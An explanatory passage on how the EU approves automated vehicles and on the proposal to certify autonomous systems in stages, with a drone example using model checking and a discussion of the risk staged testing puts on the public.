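The European Union already has rules for some fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers those that work in a predefined area, travel a fixed route between two points, or park themselves. It combines performance requirements and tests with documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must consider ordinary traffic, rare and dangerous situations, and failures of the vehicle's own parts. The regulation also includes criteria for judging simulated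 results, which are important because a simulator can be wrong by a wide margin, as the Bristol study showed.

The 2022 text defined a risk as unreasonable if it was higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. A car that was only as safe as ordinary traffic could satisfy this requirement but fall short of the UN's standard of a competent and careful driver. A draft of the 2026 amendment on Europalov, a website that tracks European law, proposed changing several definitions to fit the UN rules more closely.

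Automated vehicles are limited to 1,500 registrations of each type a year, according to Europalov. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit for cars that park themselves and took effect on 24 March 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). Starting with parking makes sense because the cars move slowly in places that engineers can describe fairly well in advance.

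### Changing the approval as evidence arrives

Manufacturers have to keep collecting evidence after approval, but these rules still centre on deciding whether a vehicle may enter service. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes approving specific uses in specific contexts and revising the list of approved uses as evidence arrives. It compares this to the US Food and Drug Administration's staged testing of drugs, which first allows limited use under close supervision.

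The proposal has three stages. Developers first build models and test components in the laboratory. They then try the system in controlled but realistic settings, deliberately looking for situations it can't handle. Finally, they put it into supervised use in the approved contexts and reduce the supervision as they learn more. They can return to an earlier stage at any time, for example to change the design.

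One example is a delivery drone that must land immediately if it loses its wireless connection, even if a delivery robot is underneath. The designers don't yet know the probability of losing the connection, p₁, or of regaining it, p₂. If they assume the two are equal, a model checker can show that the drone completes its mission safely at least about 93% of the time. If tests then show that the probabilities differ, the designers repeat the calculation. They might approve flights only where p₁ is at most 0.15, which could allow flights in a suburb but not in a city where concrete buildings weaken the signal.

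The designers could also make the drone cross between rooftops only when it can do so safely. It would then never land on the robot, whatever p₁ and p₂ are. But it might wait on a roof for a very long time, so the designers would be giving up prompt deliveries for safety.

This approach is sensible because it uses proof to establish which values of p₁ are acceptable and tests to establish where those values occur. The owner of the warehouse robot could likewise restrict it to dry floors until brake tests justified a longer stopping distance on wet ones.

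The main objection is that the public bears part of the testing risk. A vehicle whose accident rate exactly equals the permitted limit would cause three accidents, on average, over the number of trips the 3/p rule requires to test it. This is true however low the limit is, so supervised use can't establish a very low accident rate without exposing people to the risk that it is higher. The comparison with drug trials is also imperfect, because pedestrians haven't agreed to take part as trial volunteers have.

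Approving a vehicle once for every context would expose more people to whatever the earlier tests had missed. Staged approval limits that exposure, provided that regulators remove contexts as readily as they add them. When Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses in Austin, the school district could only ask the company to keep them off the road while children were travelling. Under dynamic certification, a regulator could have withdrawn approval for those hours until the company showed that its fix worked.
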